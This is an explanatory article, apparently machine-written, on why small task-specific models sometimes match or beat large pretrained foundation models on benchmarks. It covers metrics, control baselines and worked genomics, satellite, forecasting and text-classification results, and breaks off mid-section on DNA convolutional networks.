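# When simple baselines beat large pretrained models: what it shows about a benchmark

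## What is compared when a small model beats a large pretrained one?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, with data and a scoring rule, on which researchers compare models. In genomics, brain recording, satellite imaging and other fields, researchers now use benchmarks largely to show what pretrained models can do. A pretrained model, more commonly called a foundation model, is a large network that researchers first train on a large amount of general data, usually unlabelled, and then adapt to particular tasks. On several of these benchmarks, a much smaller network trained only on the task's labelled examples scores as high or higher. This result may be evidence against the pretrained model, against the benchmark, or against neither, and deciding which requires a careful look at what goes into the two scores.

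### Pretraining, fine-tuning and probing

A labelled example pairs an input with the right answer, such as thirty seconds of brain recording with the stage of sleep, or a stretch of DNA with whether it helps to switch on a gene. Researchers split a task's labelled examples into three sets. They use the training set to adjust the network's weights, the numbers that fix how it turns inputs into outputs, and the validation set to choose settings such as how many layers the network has or how fast it learns. They should use the test set only once those choices are final, and the score on it goes on the leaderboard. Tasks differ enormously in their label budget, the number of labelled examples they offer. *GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) combines nine English sentence-understanding tasks whose training sets range from 634 to 393,000 examples.

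Pretraining mostly uses unlabeled data. A common method hides part of each input and trains the network to predict the hidden part. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) used this method to train a model, also called BERT, on about 3.3 billion words from books and Wikipedia. The network learns to turn an input into a representation, an internal numerical description that it passes to its final layer. Researchers hope that a representation good enough for this prediction will also help with tasks that nobody had in mind during pretraining.

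Researchers usually apply a pretrained model to a task in one of two ways. In fine-tuning, they continue training the pretrained weights on the task's labels, normally after adding a new output layer. With a frozen probe, they keep the pretrained weights fixed and train only a small classifier on the model's representations. The probe is often linear, meaning that it can only compute weighted sums of the numbers in the representation, so it succeeds only where the answer is already present there in a fairly simple form.

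The recipe of pretraining a model and then fine-tuning it gained its reputation from results on language tasks. Fine-tuned BERT scored 80.5 on GLUE, where the recurrent network that Wang and colleagues trained separately on each task had averaged 63.9. Other fields then adopted the recipe, but Xu, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Specialized Foundation Models Struggle to Beat Supervised Baselines*, found that many of the papers presenting the new models compared them only with one another. GLUE itself favoured pretraining by design, because its designers included tasks with few labels, expecting these to make models without pretraining uncompetitive. The recurrent network also benefited from some pretraining, since its word vectors had already been learned from unlabelled web text.

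The networks in these comparisons come in four main designs. A transformer, the design of BERT and many later pretrained models, lets each position in the input use information from every other position, with weights that depend on the content. A convolutional network applies the same small pattern detectors at every position along the input. A recurrent network processes a sequence step by step, updating a summary of what came before. A feed-forward network passes a fixed list of numbers through successive layers and has no built-in representation of order or neighbourhood. Each design makes some patterns easier to learn than others, which is called its inductive bias. For example, a convolutional network can recognise a short DNA motif anywhere in a sequence, while a feed-forward network has to learn the motif separately for each position.

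### Three metrics

Accuracy is the share of test examples that a model gets right. It is misleading when one answer is much more common than the other. For example, in a hypothetical set of 1,000 brain recordings, 100 of which contain a seizure, a model that always answers "no seizure" is 90% accurate. A model that detects 50 of the seizures and raises 50 false alarms has the same accuracy, even though it is useful and the first model is not.

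The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) tells the two apart. Let TP and TN be the numbers of positives and negatives that the model labels correctly, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of misses. Then

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √( (TP + FP) × (TP + FN) × (TN + FP) × (TN + FN) )

The coefficient runs from −1 to +1, and guessing gives about 0. The model that catches half the seizures has TP = 50, FN = 50, FP = 50 and TN = 850, so its coefficient is 40,000 / 90,000, or about 0.44. For the model that always answers no, the formula gives zero divided by zero, which by convention counts as 0. In *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) should replace the ROC AUC*, Chicco and Jurman (2023) recommend the MCC because a model gets a high value only if it finds most positives, recognises most negatives, and is right in most of its positive calls and most of its negative ones.

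Many models output a confidence score instead of a yes or no, so someone has to choose the cut-off above which a case counts as positive. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, avoids that choice by using every possible cut-off. The curve plots the share of positives caught against the share of negatives wrongly flagged. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative, so random ordering gives 0.5 and perfect ordering gives 1. Chicco and Jurman object that AUROC doesn't measure how many of a model's positive predictions are correct. When positives are rare, a model can have a high AUROC even though most of its positive predictions are wrong.

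### What a score stands for, and what goes into it

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) likens a benchmark to an intelligence test. The models are the test takers, the test examples are the items, and researchers treat the total score as a sign of something they cannot observe directly. Construct validity is the degree to which the scores reflect it. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) describe a benchmark as a task and a metric that together stand in for a phenomenon. For example, school word problems marked by exact match stand in for multi-step mathematical reasoning.

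Benchmarks for pretrained models are usually meant to measure representation quality, which is how far a representation makes many tasks easier to learn, with simpler readouts or fewer labels. A score on one task is weak evidence of that. *DirectProbe* (2021) notes that the ideal representation for any single task is just the correct label, which is too specialised to be much use for other tasks. The ranking of representations can also depend on the number of labels, as Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020) show with an example in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*. Each input is a string of 100 random bits, and the label depends on whether a hidden subset of those bits adds up to an odd number. One representation is the correct label with one in ten flipped at random, and the other is the raw string. A predictor using the flipped labels reaches 90%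 accuracy at once and never improves. A predictor using the raw string learns almost nothing from 20 examples, but with somewhat more than 100 it can solve for the hidden subset and make no errors. Benchmarks with 20 and 1,000 labels would therefore rank the two representations in opposite orders. Whitney and colleagues propose fixing a target level of error and counting how many labelled examples a predictor needs to reach it.

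A score also has several causes. For models of electroencephalography (EEG, the recording of the brain's electrical activity from the scalp), *Promises & Perils of EEG Foundation Models* (Maye-Lasserre, Nguyen and Simidjievski, 2026) lists the architecture, the preprocessing of the signal, the pretrained weights, the classifier on top and the training procedure for the task. The labels and the amount of tuning also affect the score. A pretrained model may score higher because its architecture suits the signal, or because its developers tried two hundred settings for their own model and five for the rival. Once fine-tuning on the task's labels has changed the weights, the score alone can't show how much of the final representation came from pretraining and how much from the labels.

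### The baselines

A baseline removes or replaces some of these ingredients. In *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks*, Zare (2026) treats such comparisons as negative controls, each testing one alternative explanation of a model's advantage. Zare warns that a control narrows one explanation but does not rule out all the others.

The simplest baseline is a trivial predictor, a rule that ignores all or part of the input. A rule that ignores all of it, such as always giving the most common answer or always predicting the training average, shows what score is possible from the mix of labels and the choice of metric alone. On WNLI, a pronoun puzzle in GLUE, the most common answer is right 65.1% of the time, and none of the models that Wang and colleagues tried did better. A rule that ignores only part of the input tests whether the rest is enough to predict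 the answer. For GLUE's diagnostic set, where a model must judge whether one sentence follows from another, Wang and colleagues trained classifiers that saw only the second sentence. These scored near chance, as they should if the second sentence alone doesn't reveal the answer.

Classical hand-made features are measurements that specialists chose long before pretraining. For EEG, they include the signal's power in each frequency band and how the channels vary together. Researchers train a simple classifier to predict the task's labels from these features. Comparing it with a pretrained model shows whether the learned representation adds to what the field could already compute. The comparison is less informative when little effort went into the features, because any network looks good against a carelessly chosen set.

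A task-specific baseline is a network, often a small convolutional, recurrent or feed-forward one, that starts from random weights and learns only from the task's labelled data. It shows how well a model can do without pretraining when its architecture suits the data. Xu and colleagues insist on a competent practitioner's whole routine of developing the architecture, tuning the settings and then training, all on data from the target task. Most of the headline results use this baseline, but it is the least controlled, since it differs from the pretrained model in architecture, size and tuning as well as in pretraining.

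To isolate the pretrained weights, researchers need a comparison in which nothing else changes. The random-initialisation control takes the pretrained model's own architecture, fills it with random weights, freezes it and reads it out in the same way. With s for the test score, Z_P for the representation from pretrained weights and Z_0 for the one from random weights, Maye-Lasserre and colleagues define the gain from pretraining as

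Δ_pre = s(Z_P) − s(Z_0)

Z_0 is often useful, because a random network still mixes and transforms its input in ways that depend on the architecture, and a trained readout can pick out the useful combinations. For this reason, Wheeler, Kuchera and colleagues (2026), in *How Architecture and Training Affect TPC Representations Across Experiments*, use the control on particle detector data to separate the structure that comes from the architecture from the structure that training adds. *Random Initialization as a Baseline for Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) argues more generally that a pretrained model's absolute score does not measure what its pretrained weights contribute.

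The from-scratch control also keeps the pretrained model's architecture and starts from random weights, but researchers then train all the weights on the task's labels. The right comparison is with the fine-tuned pretrained model, and the difference in performance measures the value of pretraining as a starting point. The control can also help diagnose why a large model does poorly. *Matched-Input Estimates Differ in Sign Across Architectures* (2026) uses it on a task with a few hundred labelled recordings, where the cause may be that the pretrained weights hold little of use for the task or that the architecture is hard to train on so few examples.

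### Five invented scores

The numbers below are invented. They describe a task with two equally common answers and a test set of 1,000 examples.

| Model | What it learned from | Accuracy, % (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial predictor (chance) | Nothing | 50 |
| Classical features, simple classifier | Task labels, classifier only | 84 |
| Random-initialisation control | Task labels, readout only | 86 |
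| Small convolutional network | Task labels, all weights | 91 |
| Pretrained model, frozen probe | General data; task labels for the readout only | 90 |

The pretrained model scores 40 points above chance, but the random-initialisation control also scores 36 above chance. Those 36 points come from the architecture, the preprocessing, the readout and the labels, not from pretraining.

The remaining 4 points, from 86 to 90, are the only gap in the table that isolates the effect of the pretrained weights. Errors fall from 14 in a hundred to 10, so more than a quarter of the mistakes disappear. But the random network is a single draw, and another draw would score differently. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026) reports an average difference of 0.030 between two draws of the same control, on a scale from 0 to 1, which would be 3 points here. With only one draw, the 4-point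 gain is hardly secure, and researchers would want the average of several.

The probe's 6-point lead over classical features shows that it used information that these features, with this classifier, did not capture. The lead does not show that this information came from pretraining, because random weights account for 2 of the 6 points. A better test would add the classical features to both the pretrained and the random readouts and measure how much of the 4-point gap between them remains.

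The small convolutional network scored 91%, 1 point above the pretrained model. With 1,000 test examples, sampling error alone makes each score uncertain by about a point (the standard error at 90% is 0.95), so it is safer to say that the small network matches the pretrained model than that it beats it. The comparison is also uneven, because the small network trained every weight on the labels while the pretrained model trained only its readout, and fine-tuning might raise the pretrained model's score. The result does show that pretraining isn't necessary to reach 91% on this task with this many labels. It doesn't show what would happen with a tenth of the labels, or whether the same pretrained representation would work for twenty other tasks, each of which would require training the small network from scratch.

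Training the pretrained model's architecture from random weights on the same labels would help separate the effect of pretraining from that of architecture. If this control reached only 75, the small network's success would probably be due in large part to its design, and pretraining would add at least 15 points for anyone committed to the large architecture. If it reached 91, the labels would be enough to train either architecture, and pretraining could add very little on this task.

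## How do tuned supervised models fare on the tests used for pretrained ones?

Xu and colleagues compared tuned supervised models with pretrained ones on 55 tasks: 18 in genomics, nine in satellite imaging and 28 in time-series forecasting. In each field, they chose tasks on which developers had already tested pretrained models, and built task-specific baselines for them. By average score, their tuned baseline ranked first of 13 models in genomics, fourth of 15 in satellite imaging and fifth of 13 in forecasting. They released the paper in November 2024 and presented it at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2025, so the results cover pretrained models from 2024 and earlier.

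### How DASHA builds a convolutional network

A researcher who needs a network for a single task usually tries several designs by hand. Xu and colleagues had dozens of tasks, so they automated this with a five-step procedure called DASHA. It combines two existing search tools, DASH for the architecture and ASHA for the training settings.

1. Start from one or more standard convolutional networks. For DNA, Xu and colleagues used one-dimensional versions of two image-processing designs, Wide ResNet and UNet. For satellite images they used only Wide ResNet.
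2. Use DASH to choose the kernel size and dilation of every convolutional layer. The kernel size is the number of positions that a pattern detector reads at once, and the dilation is the spacing between them. A detector with kernel size 3 and dilation 4 reads every fourth position and so spans nine. DASH lets the candidate layers share weights, which makes the search quicker than training the final network.
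3. Use ASHA to try 200 combinations of training settings, such as the learning rate, for at most 20 passes through the data. ASHA drops the weaker combinations along the way, judging them by validation score.
4. Train the network with the best settings for 200 passes and keep the version with the highest validation score.
5. If there were two starting designs, keep the one that did better on the validation data, and score it on the test set.

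The search seems to adapt to the data. When Xu and colleagues repeated it with 15 random seeds on three of the smaller DNA datasets, the kernel sizes and dilations it chose clustered by dataset.

### Auto-AR and earlier linear forecasters

DASHA was less competitive at forecasting, so Xu and colleagues used a much simpler model there. *Are Transformers Effective for Time Series Forecasting?* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2022) had already compared transformers with linear models, which compute each future value as a weighted sum of past ones. The simplest linear model uses a single matrix of weights to turn the last L values into the next T. A variant called DLinear first splits the series into a trend and a remainder and applies a separate set of weights to each. *An Analysis of Linear Time Series Forecasting Models* (2024) notes that the linear models did about as well as the transformers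 and sometimes better. Both kinds of model were trained on the same task data, so the result was evidence against the transformers' architecture, not against pretraining.

DLinear then became a standard baseline. Most of the pretrained forecasters that Xu and colleagues considered had a full comparison with DLinear and with no other linear model. Xu and colleagues went back to autoregression, a method about a century old, which predicts the next value of a series from the last L values:

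x̂(t+1) = α_0 + α_1 x(t) + α_2 x(t−1) + … + α_L x(t−L+1)

Here x̂(t+1) is the prediction, the α's are coefficients learned from the training data, and L is the lookback. To forecast further ahead, the model applies the equation again, using its own predictions in place of observations. Many of the datasets have several channels, such as readings from different sensors, and the model forecasts each channel using only that channel's past values.

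Auto-AR is an automatic way of setting up this model. It first runs the KPSS test, a statistical test of whether a series keeps a stable level. If most channels fail the test, Auto-AR models the change from one time step to the next instead of the values themselves, and it ended up doing so on every task. It then chooses the lookback with the Bayesian information criterion. In the usual form, a model with k coefficients, fitted to n data points with maximum likelihood M, gets the value

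BIC = k ln(n) − 2 ln(M)

and the lowest value wins. A longer lookback therefore has to improve the fit by enough to pay for its extra coefficients. Finally, Auto-AR fits the coefficients by maximum likelihood over all the channels together. The largest model has a lookback of 512 and thus 513 coefficients.

Forecasters have long had an automatic method of this kind, Auto-ARIMA, which adds further terms to the autoregression. It had done badly on these tasks, which may have discouraged people from trying anything simpler. But most Auto-ARIMA software considers lookbacks of only up to about five time steps, because longer ones are too slow to fit. Xu and colleagues dropped the extra terms and ran the fitting on a graphics processor (GPU), which made long lookbacks practical. Auto-ARIMA's average error was 0.896, compared with 0.556 for plain autoregression with a long lookback and no tuning.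 Auto-AR's tuning lowered the error only to 0.551, so nearly all of the improvement came from the longer lookback.

### Genomics

For genomics, Xu and colleagues used the benchmark that came with the Nucleotide Transformer, a family of pretrained DNA models with up to 2.5 billion weights. Its 18 tasks use DNA stretches up to 600 letters long. In eight of them, the model predicts whether a stretch contains an enhancer or a promoter, which help switch genes on, or a splice site, where the cell cuts and rejoins RNA. In the other ten, it predicts whether a stretch of yeast DNA carries a particular histone mark, a chemical tag on the proteins that DNA wraps around. The enhancer and histone tasks are scored by the Matthews correlation coefficient, and the rest by accuracy or F1, which combines the share of positives that a model finds with the share of its positive calls that are right.

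DASHA averaged 0.761. The best pretrained model by this measure was Caduceus-PH, with 0.725, and the 500-million-weight Nucleotide Transformer trained on many species averaged 0.700. But DASHA and the multispecies model were nearly tied on average rank, which Xu and colleagues computed by ordering the 13 models on each task and averaging each model's positions. DASHA's average rank was 3.69 and the multispecies model's was 3.81, a difference of about two places in total over all 18 tasks.

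Splitting the tasks into two groups shows where the difference comes from.

| Tasks | DASHA, average score | Multispecies model (500 million), average score | Tasks on which DASHA scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enhancers, promoters and splice sites (8) | 0.846 | 0.858 | 0 |
| Histone marks (10) | 0.694 | 0.573 | 8 |
| All (18) | 0.761 | 0.700 | 8 |

The pretrained model won more tasks, ten to eight, but never by more than 0.032. DASHA won some of the histone tasks by much larger margins. It led by 0.320 on H3K4me2 and 0.308 on H3K4me3, and these two tasks account for more than half of its overall advantage.

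An average score reflects how much a model wins or loses by, which an average rank ignores. On one promoter task, DASHA was only 0.018 behind the leader but came eighth because so many models had nearly the same score. On H3K4me3, the multispecies model was 0.308 behind and came seventh. Both summaries are accurate, but someone who wanted to find splice sites would choose the wrong model by relying on the average of 0.761, because the two multispecies Nucleotide Transformers took first place on all eight non-histone tasks. DASHA's six first places were all on histone marks.

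The choice of starting network mattered a lot too. In distinguishing two kinds of splice site from other DNA, the ordinary Wide ResNet scored 0.457, UNet 0.955 and DASHA 0.979, against 0.984 for the pretrained multispecies model. With Wide ResNet as the only baseline, pretraining would have seemed to raise the score on this task by more than 0.5.

### Satellite images and forecasts

The nine satellite tasks include recognising types of land cover, crops and brick kilns. DASHA averaged 77.85%, behind three pretrained models: DOFA-Large (78.80%), DOFA-Base (78.44%) and CROMA-Large (78.03%). It beat the other eight with a network about a tenth the size of DOFA-Large. The ordinary Wide ResNet averaged 73.97%, so the search and tuning added almost four points, about four times the gap between DASHA and DOFA-Large. Comparing DOFA-Large only with the ordinary network would have shown a lead of nearly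 five points.

Pretraining does seem to have helped here, though. In each family that Xu and colleagues tested in two sizes, the larger model did better, as one would hope if the models were using their pretraining data. Pretrained models or untuned convolutional networks took first place on 12 of the 18 genomic tests, but size did not help much there. The multispecies Nucleotide Transformer with 2.5 billion weights averaged 0.697, slightly less than the version with 500 million.

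The 28 forecasting tasks come from seven datasets on electricity, weather and road traffic, each forecast 96, 192, 336 and 720 steps ahead. The metric is root-mean-square error, so lower is better. TTM, a small pretrained model with 5 million weights in its larger version, had the lowest average error at 0.538. Auto-AR averaged 0.551, about the same as MOMENT, a pretrained model with 385 million weights (0.550), and better than DLinear (0.567). Xu and colleagues call the differences marginal. But TTM was well ahead by average rank, at 2.21 to Auto-AR's 5.45. Ranks make the small difference in average error look large here because TTM's wins were slight but frequent, whereas in genomics they made a large difference in average score look small.

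Toto, a closed model, did even better than Auto-AR on the six datasets where Xu and colleagues could compare them, with an average error of 0.505 against 0.534. Most of that advantage came from one dataset, ETTh2, where Toto's mean squared error for forecasts 96 steps ahead was 0.093 and every other model's was above 0.26.

Toto also made its forecasts zero-shot, meaning without any training on the task's data. For a fair comparison with zero-shot models, Xu and colleagues trained a version of Auto-AR only on the history that comes with each test example, usually 512 values, cut into overlapping windows. This version did well on short forecasts but badly on long ones. On the dataset ETTm1, its squared error 96 steps ahead was 0.348, better than three of the four pretrained models. At 720 steps its error was 0.854, while the worst of the four pretrained models had 0.591. Pretraining on millions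 of other series evidently helped with the long forecasts.

### With a fifth of the labels

Developers often defend pretrained models as needing fewer labels. The usual benchmarks can't test this, since they provide all the labels that exist. Xu and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with 20% of each training set, using the leading pretrained models in each field.

| Field and metric | Model | All labels | 20% of labels |
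|---|---|---|---|
| Genomics, average score (higher is better) | DASHA | 0.761 | 0.595 |
| | Caduceus-PH | 0.725 | 0.610 |
| | HyenaDNA-1K | 0.708 | 0.516 |
| | Multispecies model (500 million) | 0.700 | 0.656 |
| Satellite imaging, average % (higher is better) | DASHA | 77.85 | 71.49 |
| | DOFA-Large | 78.80 | 74.26 |
| | CROMA-Large | 78.03 | 73.13 |
| | SatMAE-Large | 77.75 | 70.96 |
| Forecasting, average error (lower is better) | Auto-AR | 0.551 | 0.559 |
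| | TTM, larger version | 0.538 | 0.549 |
| | S²IP-LLM | 0.545 | 0.564 |
| | MOMENT | 0.550 | 0.594 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that the supervised models remain competitive. That is fair for forecasting, where 513 coefficients don't need much data, but generous for genomics. There, DASHA lost 0.166 and the multispecies model only 0.044, which turned the baseline's lead of 0.061 into an equal lead for the pretrained model. In satellite imaging, DOFA-Large's lead grew from about one point to nearly three.

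The genomic reversal is probably the best evidence for pretraining in the paper, but the full-label leaderboard doesn't show it. The reversal doesn't hold for every pretrained model, since HyenaDNA-1K fell even further than DASHA. Labels also weren't very scarce, because the genomic training sets range from about 5,500 to 53,000 examples, and a fifth of that is still at least 1,100. These results don't cover a laboratory with only 200 labelled sequences.

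### Was the comparison fair?

In genomics, Xu and colleagues searched for an architecture and tuned its training for every task, but they took the pretrained models' scores from published tables instead of fine-tuning those models themselves. They assume that developers try to get the best results from their own models. That is reasonable for the Nucleotide Transformer, but its team's table also supplied the scores for Enformer, DNABERT-2 and HyenaDNA, which other groups developed. Some promoter and splice-site columns in that table were also mislabelled, and Xu and colleagues had to work out the right order using a leaderboard that has since disappeared.

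This asymmetry could explain a small win, but it is unlikely to explain the histone results. Wide ResNet, without any architecture search, beat every pretrained model on seven of the ten histone tasks. Convolutions may simply suit these sequences. First place in the overall average is less secure because it did depend on the search. Without the search, Wide ResNet averaged 0.694 and UNet 0.680, both well below Caduceus-PH.

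DASHA's computing budget fell between those of two pretrained models. Developing and tuning a DASHA network took 1.82 GPU-hours per task, compared with an estimated 2.8 for tuning the 500-million-weight Nucleotide Transformer and 0.40 for Caduceus-PH. DASHA tuned the random seed along with its other settings, so the networks it selected may have done well on the validation data partly by luck. The per-task tables don't show how much any model's scores vary across seeds, and the two enhancer tasks have only 400 test examples each. A difference of 0.12 in average rank is therefore very weak evidence that one model is better than another.

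Xu and colleagues fine-tuned the pretrained satellite-imaging models themselves, trying four learning rates for each. Some of their choices favoured the pretrained models. Like the original papers, they chose these models' settings without a validation set, which tends to inflate scores, while DASHA was tuned using validation data. Other choices worked against the pretrained models. CROMA accepts only images with 12 channels, so they filled in missing channels with zeros and cut surplus ones. Without the two tasks where missing channels mattered most, CROMA-Large's lead over DASHA grows from 0.2 points to 1.1. The models they fine-tuned also scored consistently lower on older benchmarks than the models' developers had reported.

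Forecasting raises a further difficulty, because Xu and colleagues tried DASHA there, found it weaker and promoted Auto-AR instead. Choosing the type of baseline separately for each field, after seeing how each type performs, is a kind of tuning. But a competent practitioner would do the same, and they set out to compare pretrained models with what such a practitioner could build. Their results show that someone with one of these tasks and all of its labels often didn't need a pretrained model in 2024. As with any task-specific baseline, the results can't show how much pretraining contributed to a model's score.

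### Text classification, where pretraining did win

Xu and colleagues say their three fields had not yet had a "BERT moment", when a pretrained model clearly beats the supervised alternatives. Text classification had one, and the small networks researchers used at the time make a useful comparison.

Shortly before pretrained transformers became dominant, Adhikari, Ram and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Complex Neural Network Architectures for Document Classification*, compared a BiLSTM, a plain recurrent network that reads a document in both directions, with more elaborate designs. They regularised it carefully, for instance by randomly deleting words so that it couldn't rely on a few of them. On Reuters news stories it reached an F1 of 87.0, compared with 86.2 for the best of the more complex networks. On IMDB film reviews with ten possible ratings, it reached 52.8% accuracy, compared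 with 51.2%. It was slightly behind the best published results on the other two datasets. Like GLUE's recurrent baseline, it started from pretrained word vectors.

The BiLSTM was not initially compared with any pretrained transformer. A few months later, the same team added BERT to the comparison in *DocBERT* (Adhikari, Ram and colleagues, 2019). The larger version of BERT outscored the BiLSTM on all four datasets, by 2.8 to 4.7 points. The smaller version did so by 1.4 to 3.3 points, but took 40 to 90 times as long as the BiLSTM to process the same documents.

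Adhikari and colleagues then trained the BiLSTM to match the larger BERT's output probabilities as well as the correct labels. For three of the four datasets, they also enlarged the training set. On Reuters, the BiLSTM's F1 rose from 87.0 to 88.9, close to the smaller BERT's 89.0. The network could represent a better solution than the one it had learned from the original labels, so losing to a pretrained model doesn't prove that a baseline's architecture is too weak for the task.

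They also found that BERT needed 30 passes through the Reuters data. When they stopped after four, as the original BERT paper recommends, it did worse than logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers. A reader who saw only that run might have concluded that pretraining doesn't help with news stories. The published genomic scores could contain similar mistakes, and readers can't tell from the tables.

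The feed-forward case is Galke and Scherp (2021), *Bag-of-Words vs. Graph vs. Sequence in Text Classification*. Their network receives only a count of the words in a document, with no information about their order, and has a single hidden layer of 1,024 units. It beat TextGCN, a well-known network that works on a graph of words and documents, on all five datasets when the test documents were unseen during training. It still lost to BERT on all five:

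| Dataset | Word-count network, accuracy % | BERT without word positions | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters news, 8 topics | 97.3 | 97.4 | 98.0 |
| Reuters news, 52 topics | 93.9 | 94.7 | 96.2 |
| Newsgroup posts, 20 topics | 83.3 | 81.5 | 87.2 |
| Medical abstracts, 23 diseases | 64.0 | 65.2 | 71.5 |
| Film reviews, positive or negative | 76.7 | 80.4 | 86.6 |

The gap is under one point for sorting news into eight topics and almost ten for judging film reviews. A news story about wheat is likely to contain the word "wheat", whereas the meaning of a one-sentence review can depend on a "not". The middle column gives this explanation some support. When Galke and Scherp switched off BERT's word-position information during fine-tuning, it lost 6.3 points on the reviews and only 0.6 on the eight news topics. BERT was pretrained with word positions, so some of the loss may come from the disruption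 rather than the missing word order. Either way, a pretrained transformer and a word count score almost the same on an eight-topic news benchmark.

This is still roughly true. *Are We Really Making Much Progress in Text Classification?* (Scherp, Diera and colleagues, 2022), a review since extended to methods published up to May 2026, recommends fine-tuning a pretrained language model when there are enough labels. Large generative models that work from a prompt and a few examples generally did no better than much smaller fine-tuned ones, and the review prefers them only when labels are scarce. It does not cover the strongest models released since its cut-off date. The "small" models in such comparisons are usually pretrained as well, so the results support using small models and labelled data but are not evidence against pretraining. For example, *Poodle* (2025) reports that a fine-tuned BERT,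 which is itself pretrained, came close to a large language model's 93.7% on IMDB reviews.

Models based on word counts still sometimes beat pretrained ones. In *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), logistic regression on weighted counts of words and short letter sequences got 89.9% of 1,008 test items right, while a fine-tuned pretrained model got 84.2% and took about a hundred times as long per item. The logistic regression was trained separately for each of the six tasks. On *SHELF* (2026), a library-cataloguing benchmark, a word-frequency baseline came first at identifying a text's register and third at sorting texts into 21 subjects, ahead of several models with at least 335 million weights.

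*Baszta* (2026) offers a small test of whether pretraining matters more on text unlike the training data, using classifiers for unsafe Polish text. A fine-tuned Polish BERT led logistic regression by 4.3 points on data like its training set (0.911 to 0.868) and by 3.4 points on an outside dataset (0.496 to 0.462). The pretrained model's lead was slightly smaller on the outside data, where both models did far worse.

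Scherp and colleagues also complain that recent papers mostly omit simple baselines or tune them badly. Papers treat the pretrained models unevenly too. Published accuracies for the same BERT model on the same dataset and split differ by up to 13 points, which is more than BERT's largest lead over the word-count network in the table above.

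## Why do convolutional networks do well on DNA tasks?

DASHA, the tuned baseline that did so well on histone marks, builds convolutional networks, which suit DNA for a biological reason. Cells control their genes largely through motifs, which are patterns of letters that particular proteins bind. *DART-Eval* (2024), a benchmark for regulatory DNA, describes these motifs as short and fuzzy, and their arrangement as sparse. A protein will often bind even if a letter differs from the ideal pattern, and much of the surrounding DNA matters little. A convolutional network is close to a ready-made tool for finding such patterns.

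### How a filter finds a motif

A convolutional network usually receives DNA in one-hot form. Each letter becomes four numbers, one each for A, C, G and T, with a 1 for the letter that is present and 0 for the other three. A filter of width 6 has a weight for every letter at each of six places. The network lays the filter over the first six letters, adds up the weights of the letters it finds there, moves one letter along and repeats. Writing w_j(x) for the weight of letter x at the filter's jth place, the score at position i is

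score(i) = w_1(x_i) + w_2(x_(i+1)) + … + w_6(x_(i+5))

Take the TATA box, a motif found just before the start of many genes, often as TATAAA or TATATA. A filter for it might have these (invented) weights:

| Letter | Place 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | 2 | −1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| C | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| G | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| T | 2 | −1 | 2 | −1 | 1 | −1 |

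On the sequence GCTATAAAGGC, the filter fits in six positions:

| Position | Letters | Sum | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GCTATA | −1 −1 +2 +2 +1 +2 | 5 |
| 2 | CTATAA | −1 −1 −1 −1 +1 +2 | −1 |
| 3 | TATAAA | +2 +2 +2 +2 +1 +2 | 11 |
| 4 | ATAAAG | −1 −1 −1 +2 +1 −1 | −1 |
| 5 | TAAAGG | +2 +2 −1 +2 −1 −1 | 3 |
| 6 | AAAGGC | −1 +2 −1 −1 −1 −1 | −3 |

The maximum is 11, at position 3. If the network subtracts 7 from every score and replaces negative results with zero, only position 3 stays above zero. A copy of the motif with one wrong letter would also stay above zero, with a lower score, but a copy with two wrong letters would not. Adding a letter to the front of the sequence moves the maximum to position 4 but keeps it at 11, so a later layer that takes the maximum can detect the motif anywhere in the sequence.

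Biologists scored motifs this way long before neural networks, using tables of weights. Each weight is the logarithm of the ratio between a letter's frequency at one position in the motif and its frequency elsewhere. A convolutional network has to learn its weights from the labels, but this filter has only 24 weights, and every position in every training sequence helps to set them. A transformer has no built-in preference for neighbouring letters and has to learn from data that they matter. *Revisiting Convolution Architecture in the Realm of DNA Foundation Models* (Bo, Mao and colleagues, 2025) argues that the local bias of convolutional networks lets them make better use of small training sets.

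Later layers can combine motifs that lie further apart. ConvNova, the network that Bo and colleagues designed, uses filters of width 9 with dilations of 1, 1, d, d² and d³, so a stack of five layers spans

1 + 8 × (1 + 1 + d + d² + d³)

letters. That is 41 letters for d = 1 and 689 for d = 4. Bo and colleagues varied this span on four of the histone tasks from the Nucleotide Transformer benchmark. When the network could combine information over only about 15% of the input instead of all of it, its MCC (multiplied by 100, as are all MCC values in this section) rose from 60.2 to 67.2 on H3K4me3, from 53.7 to 57.5 on H3K4me2 and from 66.2 to 70.7 on H3K14ac. On H3K9ac it fell from 68.1 to 65.5. The first two are the marks on which DASHA had its largest leads, which fits the idea that their labels depend mostly on local patterns. Bo and colleagues had pretrained these networks on the human genome,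 so the experiment is about architecture and not about doing without pretraining.

Not every convolutional network does well on DNA tasks. Bo and colleagues also built a version of ConvNova that takes in a longer stretch of DNA by repeatedly downsampling the sequence, as a U-Net does. It scored 45.7 on a splice-site task where the dilated version scored 96.5. They attribute the low score to the downsampling, but the U-Net that Xu and colleagues trained scored 95.5 on the same task, so the problem may be that particular version or how it was trained.

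### DNABERT-2 against two convolutional networks

In *DNA Language Models*, Karpinsky, Mozziconacci and Delcey (2026) compared two convolutional networks, a U-Net and ConvNova, with a transformer on the 28 datasets of the GUE benchmark. They tested each design with and without pretraining on 32.5 billion letters of DNA from 135 species. Zhou, Ji and colleagues (2023) released GUE in *DNABERT-2*, along with a pretrained transformer of the same name that has 117 million weights.

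| Task family (number of datasets) | DNABERT-2, pretrained | DNABERT-2, not pretrained | U-Net, pretrained | U-Net, not pretrained | ConvNova, pretrained | ConvNova, not pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yeast histone marks (10) | 56.0 | 42.3 | 47.1 | 47.1 | 55.0 | 55.0 |
| Human promoters (6) | 77.4 | 54.3 | 81.7 | 81.2 | 74.3 | 74.1 |
| Human transcription-factor binding (5) | 70.1 | 32.9 | 42.2 | 43.9 | 44.4 | 47.2 |
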